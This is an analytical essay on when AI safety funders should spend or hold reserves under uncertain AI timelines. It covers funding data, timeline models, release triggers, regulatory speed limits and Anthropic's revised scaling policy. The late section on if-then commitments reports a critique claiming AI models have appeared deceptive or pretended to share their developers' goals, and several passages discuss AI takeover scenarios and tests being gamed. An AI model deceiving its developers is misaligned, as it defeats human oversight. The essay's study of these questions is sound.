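The largest funder's recent record gives some evidence on whether spending can rise by 25% in a year or triple. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

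Growth of two to three times a year is far above the 25% threshold in the example, but this is growth in commitments, which are promises of money, and the research may follow months or years later. If commitments measured useful work, the ramp-up limit would hardly matter and funders could wait for news. FAR.AI, a research organisation, obtained over $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) says the money will allow a significant expansion, but the size of the commitments doesn't show how quickly FAR.AI can hire and produce results.

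The best evidence on quality comes from Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who is quoted in an essay on the blog The Counterfactual. Over a year, his team tripled its staff and roughly tripled the grants it made, and the team thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. Under the deadline model with an exponent of 0.3, tripling a year's spending multiplies the knowledge gained that year by only 1.39, so the average dollar would buy less than half as much as before. The difference could arise because the number of good projects also grew over the year, or because the team judged its grants too generously. The team was assessing its own work, in many cases probably before there were results to examine.

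Staff shortages are easier to observe. According to the same essay, the whole field has 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers, and three investigators at Coefficient Giving moved $140 million in a year. At that rate, moving $1 billion a year would take about 21 investigators. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff say they extended a job application deadline to May 24 because too few people had applied. They also name the supply of founders as a bottleneck, though they think grantmakers with time to look can find more.

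*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* also describes how Coefficient Giving reacted when its staff's expected timelines shortened. The team put more effort into finding people to start organisations that nobody had proposed. This takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications, so the team had to close an open call for proposals, though it would have preferred to do both. A funder that had hired more grantmakers before its beliefs changed could have done both.

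Growth has also been uneven. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Manifund, a much smaller funder, at $6 million for both 2025 and 2026. The Counterfactual essay argues that the few thousand people working on AI risk can't absorb billions of dollars for research, whereas advertising, media and political campaigns can, because those industries already exist. If so, the ramp-up limit depends on what the funder wants to buy. A funder planning a publicity campaign can wait for news more easily than one building a research field. However, the essay advocates political spending, and it shows only that those industries can use the money, not how much safety it would buy.

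### What decides the direction

| Condition | Favours holding back | Favours spending early |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up limit | Useful spending can grow quickly after news | Useful spending can grow only slowly |
| Lead time of signals | Enough time to expand before AI arrives | Too little time to expand |
| Accuracy of signals | High, if spending can grow quickly | High, if spending can grow only slowly |
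| Return on savings | High | Low |
| Relevance of early work | Early work goes out of date | Early work stays useful or makes later work more productive |
| Success curve | Close to a straight line | A steep S-curve, with success nearly certain if AI comes late |

Accuracy has no direction of its own. It strengthens whichever effect the other conditions produce.

Returns and relevance can matter more than learning. In the three-period example without a ramp-up limit, a return of 10% per period lowers first-period spending from 0.444 to 0.416 with no signal, and from 0.407 to 0.377 with a perfect one. If instead a fifth of the first period's research is useless by the time AI arrives, first-period spending is 0.339 with no signal and 0.305 with a perfect one. With no signal, the loss of relevance cuts first-period spending by 0.106, nearly three times as much as the prospect of a perfect signal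 does. A funder with limited time for analysis may therefore do better to study which research will stay relevant than to calculate the effect of future forecasts.

The success curve can reverse the sign even when spending can grow without limit. Suppose the chance of success in the three-period example is

1 / (1 + e^(−20·(R − 1.5)))

where R is knowledge at arrival. With no signal, the funder still spends 0.444 in the first period, and its chance of success is 3% if AI comes early and 97% if it comes late. With a perfect signal, it should spend 0.480. After late news, it will have a chance of about 99% almost regardless of what it spent at the start, so it can set first-period spending mainly for the early case. Its chance there rises to 15%, and its overall chance goes from 50% to 57%. If the curve is half as steep, a perfect signal leaves first-period spending almost unchanged, at 0.442.

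Funders with the same beliefs may therefore need opposite advice, depending on how much they already spend. In Cook and Corlouer's medium-difficulty case, a funder whose median AI arrival date moves from 2040 to 2030 should go from spending about 12% of its capital a year to about 30%. Coefficient Giving's commitments are growing by more than this 2.5-fold increase in 2026. A funder spending 3% that learns it should spend 35% would need to grow nearly twelvefold, which takes more than two years even if it can triple its useful spending every year. The second funder therefore has much more reason to expand before its beliefs change.

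## What do those who plan under uncertain timelines advise?

In 2014, the median date for roughly human-level AI in a survey of 174 experts was 2040. With about 25 years apparently left, Ord advised people in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* to spend the next decade mainly building their ability to do safety work, and to leave most of the research for later. His own median is now 2038, only twelve years away, and his advice has changed. Others planning under the same uncertainty disagree about how much weight to put on early arrival and how much money to keep for later.

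### Prepare first, research later

Ord argued for delaying research because of nearsightedness, the difficulty of aiming at a distant danger. Someone who spent ten years on the safety of self-improving AI might find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

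Other kinds of work gain from an early start. *Course setting* means working out which direction the whole effort should take, and a correction saves more the sooner it comes. *Self-improvement* covers education, better-run organisations and political influence, which people can use for longer if they acquire them early. *Growth* means anything that multiplies later labour, such as investing money or recruiting people who recruit others. Some research also has to happen in sequence. Ord was unsure how early it would need to start, though examples from business suggested a couple of years at most.

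These estimates depend on having decades. Ord suggested that an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. A movement that grows by 20% a year needs about 25 years to turn one hour into a hundred. At that rate, one hour becomes about nine in twelve years and only two and a half in five years. Nearsightedness also matters less as arrival gets closer. Both effects weaken the case for preparing first.

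The advice works better as a rule about the time remaining than as a fixed schedule. A funder following the schedule would have started moving towards research in 2024, regardless of how forecasts had changed. Under the rule, a funder would move when its own forecast shortened, and one whose median forecast is now 2032 should already be funding mostly research. Even in 2014, Ord allowed for some early research if it showed whether a risk was credible, gave the field academic standing or attracted recruits.

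### Extra weight on early arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted most of this but argued for more work aimed at early arrival. One more researcher makes more difference if AI comes soon, because only the people working now can prepare for it, while many others will have had time to help if it comes late.

He compared arrival within 20 years (S) with arrival 20 to 70 years away (L). When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. An extra unit of work is then worth about 1/r, where r is the total spent by the deadline. The value of work aimed at early arrival, divided by the value of work aimed at late arrival, is

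p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of each case and n measures how well today's work fits it. Nearsightedness enters through n. It favours work aimed at early arrival, because researchers can see more clearly what would help.

His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that adding 1% to all the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher until the deadline. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI comes. The ratio then depends only on the probabilities and on h, the amount of past work:

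p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Fit of today's work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total resources by the deadline, late to early | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Past work, late to early | 3 | 1–10 |

Using the median estimates, direct work on early arrival is worth 3.3 times as much as direct work on late arrival. For work that mainly attracts other people, the ratio is 0.66, so late arrival is the better target. The estimates are rough, and combining the most extreme ones gives ratios from 0.12 to 153 in the first model. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion.

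Forecasts have changed since 2015, but the formula still applies with a shorter cut-off. Ord now gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance within five years, so the odds of early versus late arrival are 0.25. Suppose late arrival means fifteen years from now, today's work fits both cases equally well, and only work from now on counts. If the field's spending stays constant, three times as much work will be done before late arrival as before early arrival, which still leaves late arrival as the better target (0.25 × 3 = 0.75). If spending grows by 10% a year, the multiple is 5.2 and early arrival is better by a factor of 1.3. The two targets are equally good when spending grows by a little over 5% a year, and AI safety funding has recently grown much faster than that.

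But as Cotton-Barratt pointed out, the result depends on logarithmic returns. On the S-shaped curve in the deadline model, an extra unit of knowledge raises the chance of success, Q, in proportion to Q(1 − Q). If the chance would be 10% after an early arrival and 50% after a late one, the extra unit is worth 2.8 times as much in the late case, but if the chances are 50% and 90%, it is worth 2.8 times as much in the early case. The neglect of early arrival is therefore a reason to work on it only if existing work has already given success a realistic chance.

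### Broad timelines and slow projects

Ord's March 2026 Forethought essay, *Broad Timelines*, gives his current forecast. He argues that planners should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people still disagree. Anyone with a narrow range of dates has to assume that equally informed people almost never see things more clearly, when in fact they do about half the time.

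Ord warns against two responses to this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. The other is to wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude, hurried measures will be possible.

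He advises hedging, which here means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared then. He strongly recommends this to governments, academics and civil society. He thinks the people already working on AI risk may have gone further and bet on early arrival, though he isn't sure. One reader disagreed, arguing that researchers had put too little effort into delaying AI, which may be the best response if timelines are short.

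The Forethought essay also defends work that takes five years or more, such as founding a field, training students or building an organisation. Ord gives two examples. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and it now has more than 10,000 members. When he first heard of AI governance ten years ago, it was one man's proposal, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose both examples after they had succeeded, so they show how much such work can achieve but not how often it succeeds.

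How much more valuable a slow project must be depends on the forecast. Ord's figure of 1 in 5 means that a five-year project must be worth 1.25 times as much as one that pays off immediately. Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI is 2030, so the slow project must be worth at least twice as much. Ord adds that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, so the slow project must be worth even more. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

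Slow projects also have to suit a world different from today's. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, other companies may be in the lead, China's chip industry may be able to compete, and AI may have caused high unemployment. Ord advises people who take late arrival seriously to rely less on today's politics and technology, and to avoid claims that would discredit them if AI takes longer than expected.

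### Can partial evidence still help?

Ord's argument against waiting for certainty doesn't rule out a feedback policy. Suppose a training programme costs 10 a year for five years and brings benefits worth 80 if timelines are long and nothing if they are short. The funder puts the chance of short timelines at 40%. Committing to all five years has an expected value of 0.6 × 80 − 50, or −2, so the funder should turn the programme down.

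Now suppose the funder can review the programme after one year, using the earlier signal of an AI system completing a month-long research project. If the signal appears, the chance of long timelines falls to 33%. The remaining four years would cost 40 and bring an expected benefit of 27, so the funder stops. There is a 64% chance that the signal doesn't appear. In that case, the chance of long timelines rises to 75%, and continuing is worth 60 − 40 = 20. Ignoring the chance that AI arrives in the first year, the programme is now worth 0.64 × 20 − 10, or +2.8.

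The signal makes a bad investment worthwhile even though the funder remains far from certain. A planner who shares Ord's doubts about resolution can therefore use reviews to support more slow projects, as long as the funder will stop when the evidence warrants it and most of the cost comes after the review.

### How much does work achieve in each scenario?

Cotton-Barratt's argument about neglected scenarios concerns *leverage*, the expected impact of an effort if AI arrives at a particular time. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Forethought presents as a rough research note, considers several other influences on leverage and compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

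| Full automation by the end of | What Forethought expects |
|---|---|
| 2027 | A leading US company gets there first and capabilities then rise quickly. The AI safety community is rich but can't spend most of its money usefully in time. |
| 2035 | The US probably still leads, perhaps through new companies or a government project. Progress after automation is slower. |
| 2045 | China and the US are about equally likely to lead. People may have a long period in which to use human-level AI workers. |

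Early arrival leaves less time for others to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, so each person's work may reduce it more. But preventing a takeover is worth more if the future then goes well. Two contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated the value of a future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities. Mia's figures come first in each cell.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
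| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Putting people with good enough values in power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people reflecting and cooperating well | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product, as stated in the note | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

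Mia's 2045 probabilities actually multiply to 0.16, which narrows the gap with 2035 but doesn't change the order of the dates. Her values are several times higher than Will's, mostly because of the third row, but only the ratios between dates matter when choosing a target. Someone should aim at 2027 instead of 2035 only if they could reduce takeover risk 29% more (on Mia's figures) or 54% more (on Will's) in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one.

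Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because money is harder to use quickly, so they should aim closer to 2035. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively aim for later dates such as 2045. Their work is wasted if AI takes over, and a takeover is less likely if society has had longer to prepare.

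One reader objected that the note hardly explains why the US would lose its lead. Forethought mentions China's prospects of making its own advanced chips and expanding industrial production. The premise that the US loses its lead greatly affects the figures. Mia gives China a 10% chance of a decisive lead in the 2027 scenario and a 50% chance in the 2045 one. If both countries' chances stayed at their 2027 levels, her other assumptions would imply an 89% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power in 2045, up from 75%. The product would rise to about 0.19, still below the value for 2035. Chinese influence also lowers some of her other estimates for 2045, so removing the premise completely might close the gap.

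Mia and Will caution that the same exercise on another day could have put the highest value on short timelines. They say that considering the value of the future matters more than their numbers.

### Multiplying leverage by probability

The Forethought note deliberately leaves out how likely each date is, so its leverage estimates can't settle what anyone should do. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by 2 percentage points if full automation comes in 2027 and by 1 point if it comes in 2035. With Mia's values, leverage is 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 in the first scenario and 1 × 0.27 = 0.27 in the second. If the researcher gives the scenarios probabilities of 15% and 40%, the expected impacts are

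2027: 0.15 × 0.42 = 0.063

2035: 0.40 × 0.27 = 0.108

Work aimed at 2035 is better, although each hour would achieve less if that scenario came about. Work aimed at 2027 becomes better once 2027 is at least 64% as likely as 2035. A planner who considered only leverage would pick 2027 even if it had a 1% chance, and one who considered only probability would ignore how much the work could achieve.

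A funder can split effort between the two scenarios. If returns are logarithmic and the estimates describe equal amounts of effort, the best split is proportional to the two products, with 37% of the effort aimed at 2027 and 63% at 2035.

Work aimed at one AI arrival date may also help if AI arrives at another. A reader of *Broad Timelines*, who gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, thought most people should focus on short timelines, partly because such work stays useful if AI takes longer. The reader expected work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI came sooner. In the example, if work aimed at 2035 were useless in 2027, work aimed at 2027 would be the better choice if it kept at least 42% of the value of the 2035 work should AI arrive in 2035. Forethought agrees that urgent research builds a community that can move to other problems later, but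 warns that some projects for long timelines need to start now.

### The case for reserves

The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known advocate of *patient philanthropy*. He argues that donors who care equally about people whenever they live should often invest their money and give later, because governments and most other donors are impatient and spend too much early. A patient donor's fund can grow until it buys far more than it would today.

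AI arrival weakens this argument for safety funders, whose saved money may become worthless. If a dollar buys the same amount of safety each year, saving it for a year is worthwhile only when

(1 + r)(1 − h) > 1

where r is the return and h the chance of arrival during the year. Ord's 1 in 5 over five years is about 4.4% a year, so the return has to exceed 4.6%. Kokotajlo's current hazard of about 12% requires 13.6%. In 2014 Ord expected investments to double the labour a donor could buy in two or three decades, which is a return of only 2% to 4% a year. Faster growth is possible, and Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year, but also notes that a movement can fizzle out, lose its resources or drift from its values.

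Diminishing returns can justify keeping some money even when this test fails. The rule also leaves out other people's money. If new donors will make each dollar worth 10% less next year, keeping money requires a return of about 16% under Ord's hazard.

Another argument for saving is that AI systems may soon do safety research themselves. A funder can't hire a thousand experienced researchers in a month, but Forethought argues that once AI can do a job, the funder could hire as many equally skilled AI workers as it can afford. In Cook and Corlouer's fire alarm model, spending has an exponent of 0.05, so ten times the spending gives only 12% more research. If AI labour raised the exponent to 0.9, ten times the spending would give nearly eight times as much research.

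But the reserve is worth holding only if AI can do useful safety research for a period while humans still control it. Forethought expects a long period of this kind only if AI comes later and progress is slower. In its 2027 scenario, there is little time to use AI for this research before superintelligence. If the funder puts the chance of a usable period at 30%, a dollar must buy more than 3.3 times as much research then as it would now to be worth saving. The funder would also need to have trained people beforehand to choose the questions and check the answers.

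### What the largest funder has done

Most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025), the couple's goal is to give as much as possible as quickly as they can. In *Our Story*, they promise to continue until they have given away the last dollar. Tuna says in a conversation published by Stanford PACS that they are approaching "a spend-down rate", a pace of giving that will eventually exhaust their fortune.

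Coefficient Giving (2025) put Good Ventures' available assets at roughly 50% above their level at the end of 2023, which is growth of about 22% a year if it took two years. That is well above even the 13.6% in the example, so past saving looks good on this measure. However, two years of rapid growth is weak evidence about future returns.

Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. More than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. The remaining $800 million or so is about 4% of the couple's wealth, which Fortune estimated at $20 billion. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organisation was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, which would be 10% of that wealth if Good Ventures supplied all the money.

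Coefficient Giving gives shorter timelines as one reason for expanding its AI work. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking cites rapid progress, AI coding agents, AI companies' revenue and personal experience using AI. The organisation now has a team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. It has also simplified approvals, so a typical grant needs only one sign-off besides the investigator's. It approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

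Beliefs about AI explain only part of the increase. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It called this "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state" and attributed it mainly to growing expectations of future giving from Good Ventures and other funders. It also plans to spend faster across the rest of its global health and wellbeing portfolio (*We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving*, 2026). A funder that expects much more money in its field has a reason to spend sooner even if its timelines haven't changed.

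Much of that money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Smith cites an estimate that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% a year, that would be nearly $40 billion annually, but Berger said he had "basically no idea" what to expect. Coefficient Giving wants organisations to be ready to use such funds, and argues that money is worth more to them today than in two years because they need time to hire and plan. In explaining the increase, it does not mention holding a reserve for a later signal or for AI labour. If the new donors appear, their money could serve as that reserve, but Coefficient Giving would not control when they spent it or on what.

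## Can the reaction be written down in advance?

A funder that keeps a reserve can wait for evidence before deciding what would make it spend the money, or it can publish a rule now, such as "if an AI system completes a month-long research project without help, we will release $200 million within 60 days". The rule is a small feedback policy, and the observation that activates it is a *trigger*.

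A written trigger saves time, because the funder can argue about the evidence and choose the grants beforehand. It also lets other people plan around the money. A research group that knows what would trigger a release can prepare a hiring plan, which it probably wouldn't do based on a vague assurance. A written trigger also guards against motivated delay. The staff in charge of a reserve can always find a reason to wait for one more result, because everyone can see when they release money too early, but nobody can prove they have waited too long until AI has arrived. If they agree in advance that a signal has a likelihood ratio of 3, it is harder for them to decide afterwards that it was only 1.5.

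However, the funder has to pick the observation before it knows how AI will develop. AI might become dangerous without ever completing that kind of project, or a developer might train a system specifically to pass the test. A committee could allow for these possibilities only if it decided case by case instead of being bound by the rule.

### When to release a reserve

Suppose that releasing the reserve now, compared with holding it, gains B if timelines are short and costs C if they are long. If b is the funder's credence in short timelines, the expected gain is

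b·B − (1 − b)·C

This is positive when b is greater than C/(B + C). With B = 3 and C = 1, the threshold is 25%, so the funder should release the money even if it thinks long timelines are almost three times as likely as short ones.

The threshold odds are C to B, or 1 to 3. A funder that starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so it needs a signal with a likelihood ratio of 3. For a starting credence p, the required ratio is (C/B) × (1 − p)/p.

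| Starting credence in short timelines | Ratio needed if B = 3 and C = 1 | Ratio needed if B = 1 and C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 |
| 10% | 3 | 9 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 4 |

The month-long research project had a likelihood ratio of 3 in the earlier example, so its completion would bring a funder that starts at 10% exactly to the 25% threshold. If no AI system completes such a project in the first year, the funder's credence falls to 5.3%. If one then does so in the second year, with the same yearly chances, the credence rises only to 14%. A trigger based on an observation therefore needs an expiry date. A trigger based on a credence ("release at 25%") stays correct as evidence accumulates, but the staff can argue about what their credence is.

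The funder can also split the reserve. The first grants usually do the most good, so B is larger for them. If B is six times C for the first quarter of the money, the funder should release that quarter when its credence reaches 14% and keep the rest until its credence rises further.

This calculation assumes the funder must expand now or never. If better evidence is coming and the funder could still expand in time, the option value of waiting raises the threshold. If useful spending can grow only slowly, the threshold is lower.

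### False alarms and missed alarms

Many measures of AI progress give a score instead of a yes or no, so the funder has to choose a cut-off. Suppose the score averages 0 if timelines are long and 2 if they are short, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A score of s then has a likelihood ratio of e^(2s − 2), which reaches 3 at s = 1.55. The table keeps the starting credence of 10%, with B = 3 and C = 1.

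| Cut-off | Chance of a false alarm if timelines are long | Chance of a missed alarm if timelines are short | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 0.110 |
| 1.55 | 6% | 33% | 0.148 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 69% | 0.087 |

Even with the best cut-off, 45% of releases would be false alarms, because long timelines are much more likely to begin with. A funder that used this cut-off would often look careless. Raising it to 2.5 would make about 85% of releases correct but give up about two-fifths of the expected gain.

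A cut-off that suits a single reading can be far too low if the funder checks the measure every month. If timelines are long and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve readings is 53%. Requiring two high readings in a row cuts this to about 4%. The funder would still have a 99% chance of catching short timelines within the year, but at least a month later than if it acted on one high reading. Repeating a test removes only errors that vary between readings, however. If the tasks themselves are flawed, or the developer has trained on them, every reading will be wrong in the same direction.

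### Will the planner still want to follow the rule?

Economists call a rule *time-consistent* if the person who made it will still want to follow it when the time comes. The 25% threshold is time-consistent as long as the funder's estimates of B and C stay the same, because the funder would choose to release the money at 26% anyway. A rule that is not time-consistent depends on a promise that its maker may break.

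*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator facing this problem. An AI firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out beneficial or harmful. Scaling is irreversible. The firm and the regulator both learn from scaling and from the passage of time, and the firm may know more. The firm takes more risk than is good for society because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

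Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no tax, fixed cap or other scheme of charges does better for the regulator in the worst case than an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it had direct control, makes that pace the maximum, and adjusts the maximum as it learns. It charges the firm nothing for staying below the limit.

Here "worst case" covers everything the firm might know and every preference the model allows it to have. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no rule can guarantee more than direct control would achieve. The speed limit guarantees at least that much, because if a firm that is keener on risk than society chooses to go slower than the limit, going slower is at least as good for society too.

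When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that is time-consistent. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe several ways in which other rules fail:

- The firm expects the regulator to revise the rule, so it changes its behaviour now to influence the revision.
- The regulator learns that some of the cases it was guarding against are impossible, and the rule no longer makes sense.
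- The technology has already grown so much that the regulator has lost its reason to follow through.

The learning in this model is only about whether the technology is harmful, not about when AI will arrive, so the result doesn't show how a funder should respond to news about timelines. The model also assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit, and it leaves open where the limit should be. The result does suggest that a planner will have less reason to abandon a rule later if the rule tells them to recalculate from current evidence.

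### Committing before anyone knows whether safety research works

Gan gives his regulator a harder task, because it has to commit to a rule before it knows how productive safety research is. As described earlier, the regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe and also allow no more than 30 months of development, 12 more than at full speed. Gan's solution is a fixed schedule, which he calls *learn-then-replay*:

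1. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research and does not improve its models.
2. It then follows its original development path, exactly a year late.

The second step takes only a small share of the lab's computing power because that power doubles every six months in the scenario. After a year the lab has four times as much, so it can repeat its original research with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research until development ends in month 30.

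At full speed, the scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under learn-then-replay, the chance is 2% if safety research is as productive as Gan's starting estimate, and 8% if it is 0.69 times as productive, the lowest productivity at which this schedule meets both limits. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose all the value of the lab's services over two years and 13% over five. Gan does not weigh this loss against the lower risk.

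If productivity is below 0.57 times the starting estimate, no rule can meet both limits. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times, Gan can't say whether one exists. Better evidence about productivity would also reduce the loss to customers from keeping the promise. If the regulator could rule out anything below the starting estimate, the lab would need to learn for only 7.5 months, and customers would lose 4.1% of five-year services. The chance of catastrophe at the starting estimate would then be 8%, because this shorter schedule has no safety margin.

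Under every rule in the model, something has to vary when productivity differs from the estimate. If a lab slows down just enough to stay under the hazard cap, the delay grows from 12 months at the starting estimate to 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. If a rule instead fixes how the lab divides its computing power, the dates stay the same but the risk changes. Gan tests minimum shares for customers and safety research. If that research proves useless, these minimums raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer operating dangerous models and learns nothing. A funder writing a rule faces a similar choice between a fixed release date and a fixed standard of evidence.

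Learning first is not always best. In the earlier pause example, month 9 was the best start when safety research became more productive and early knowledge went out of date. With a hazard cap about three times looser than the original, however, a 12-month pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8, and the best start in that range is month 13.5. An earlier pause would not produce enough lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and a later one would begin after the hazard had passed the cap. Under the original cap, no pause of this kind works at any date.

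The size of these benefits depends on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, and Gan assumes that the lab obeys and that somebody can measure the hazard. Regulators would also have to tell safety research from capability research, which he acknowledges is difficult. The 8% figure also assumes that what researchers learn from the first models protects all later ones. If half of that knowledge were lost, learn-then-replay would need safety research to be more productive than the starting estimate.

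### If-then commitments

AI developers have tried to write such rules for themselves. Karnofsky (2024) calls them *if-then commitments*: if an AI model has a certain capability, the developer will delay it unless certain protections are in place. He helped develop the idea with METR in 2023.

The trigger in his detailed example, from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), is a model that could give a college-educated person a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of mass casualties, within six months and with about $50,000. A developer with such a model may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get this help from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

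People who disagree about timelines can accept the same commitment. Those who think the capability will arrive soon can expect protections soon, while those who expect it late or never are agreeing to little more than regular testing. A developer that expects the capability in three years can also plan to have the protections ready by then.

Nobody can run the ideal test, which would involve novices making real weapons, so developers mostly use easier ones, such as questions about biology. These can miss a dangerous capability if the testers don't find the right prompts or tools, and they can raise a false alarm if the model has memorised the answers. Karnofsky recommends that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests show that the capability is near, instead of waiting for proof that it is present. In the example with scores, this means a lower cut-off, which leads to fewer missed capabilities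 and more false alarms.

He did not expect voluntary commitments to keep risks low on their own, and thought regulation would have to follow. He also suggested an escape clause that would release a developer from its commitment if a rival that had made no such commitment was close to building a more capable model. In 2024, Transformer reported on a looser form of the idea, a policy blueprint that matches possible conditions to candidate responses. Governments could act faster with the responses ready, but nobody could rely on them to act.

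### The pledge that Anthropic removed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced that commitment.

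Anthropic (2026) says that its old policy worked in some respects. It led the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds were much less clear than expected. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Governments moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest security standards.

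Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the redesign, gives a more personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that a rigid commitment helps prevent bad decisions if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the necessary security by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thinks such a pause would have been a mistake while competitors continued. He also says that the approaching thresholds put pressure on the company's risk assessments that distorted them. The trigger was meant to prevent motivated reasoning about how to respond, but it had created a motive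 to reason badly about whether it had been met.

Karnofsky says the policy always allowed revisions and was never meant to bring about a large voluntary pause. He accepts that it easily gave the impression of an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

Critics worry that companies will do the wrong thing when a decision becomes expensive, and that flexible policies give them room to justify it. Karnofsky considers this "fair as far as it goes". *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a related complaint about the whole industry. It argues that someone writing a commitment in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' goals, that models have now done this, or nearly so, and that companies should therefore pause. These triggers were chosen in hindsight, but the argument does show how easily people get used to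 a warning sign that nobody wrote down.

The timing supports the critics, because Anthropic changed the pledge when its leaders thought it might soon require a major sacrifice, which is when a promise matters most. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, the company no longer had a reason to follow through. But keeping the pledge wouldn't necessarily have been better. If one company's pause would mainly let less careful competitors take the lead, pausing would have been a bad response even if the trigger was accurate.

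The threshold formula helps explain why ambiguity mattered more for the pause than for the earlier protections. Filters and better security cost relatively little, so C is small compared with B, and adopting them makes sense even at a low probability of danger. Anthropic did so in May 2025 without proof that the risk was high. A pause that costs nine times as much as it would gain is worthwhile only above 90%, and current tests can't provide that confidence. Critics can still dispute the inputs, because Anthropic estimated the costs itself, and a company's costs include lost revenue that may matter much less to everyone else.

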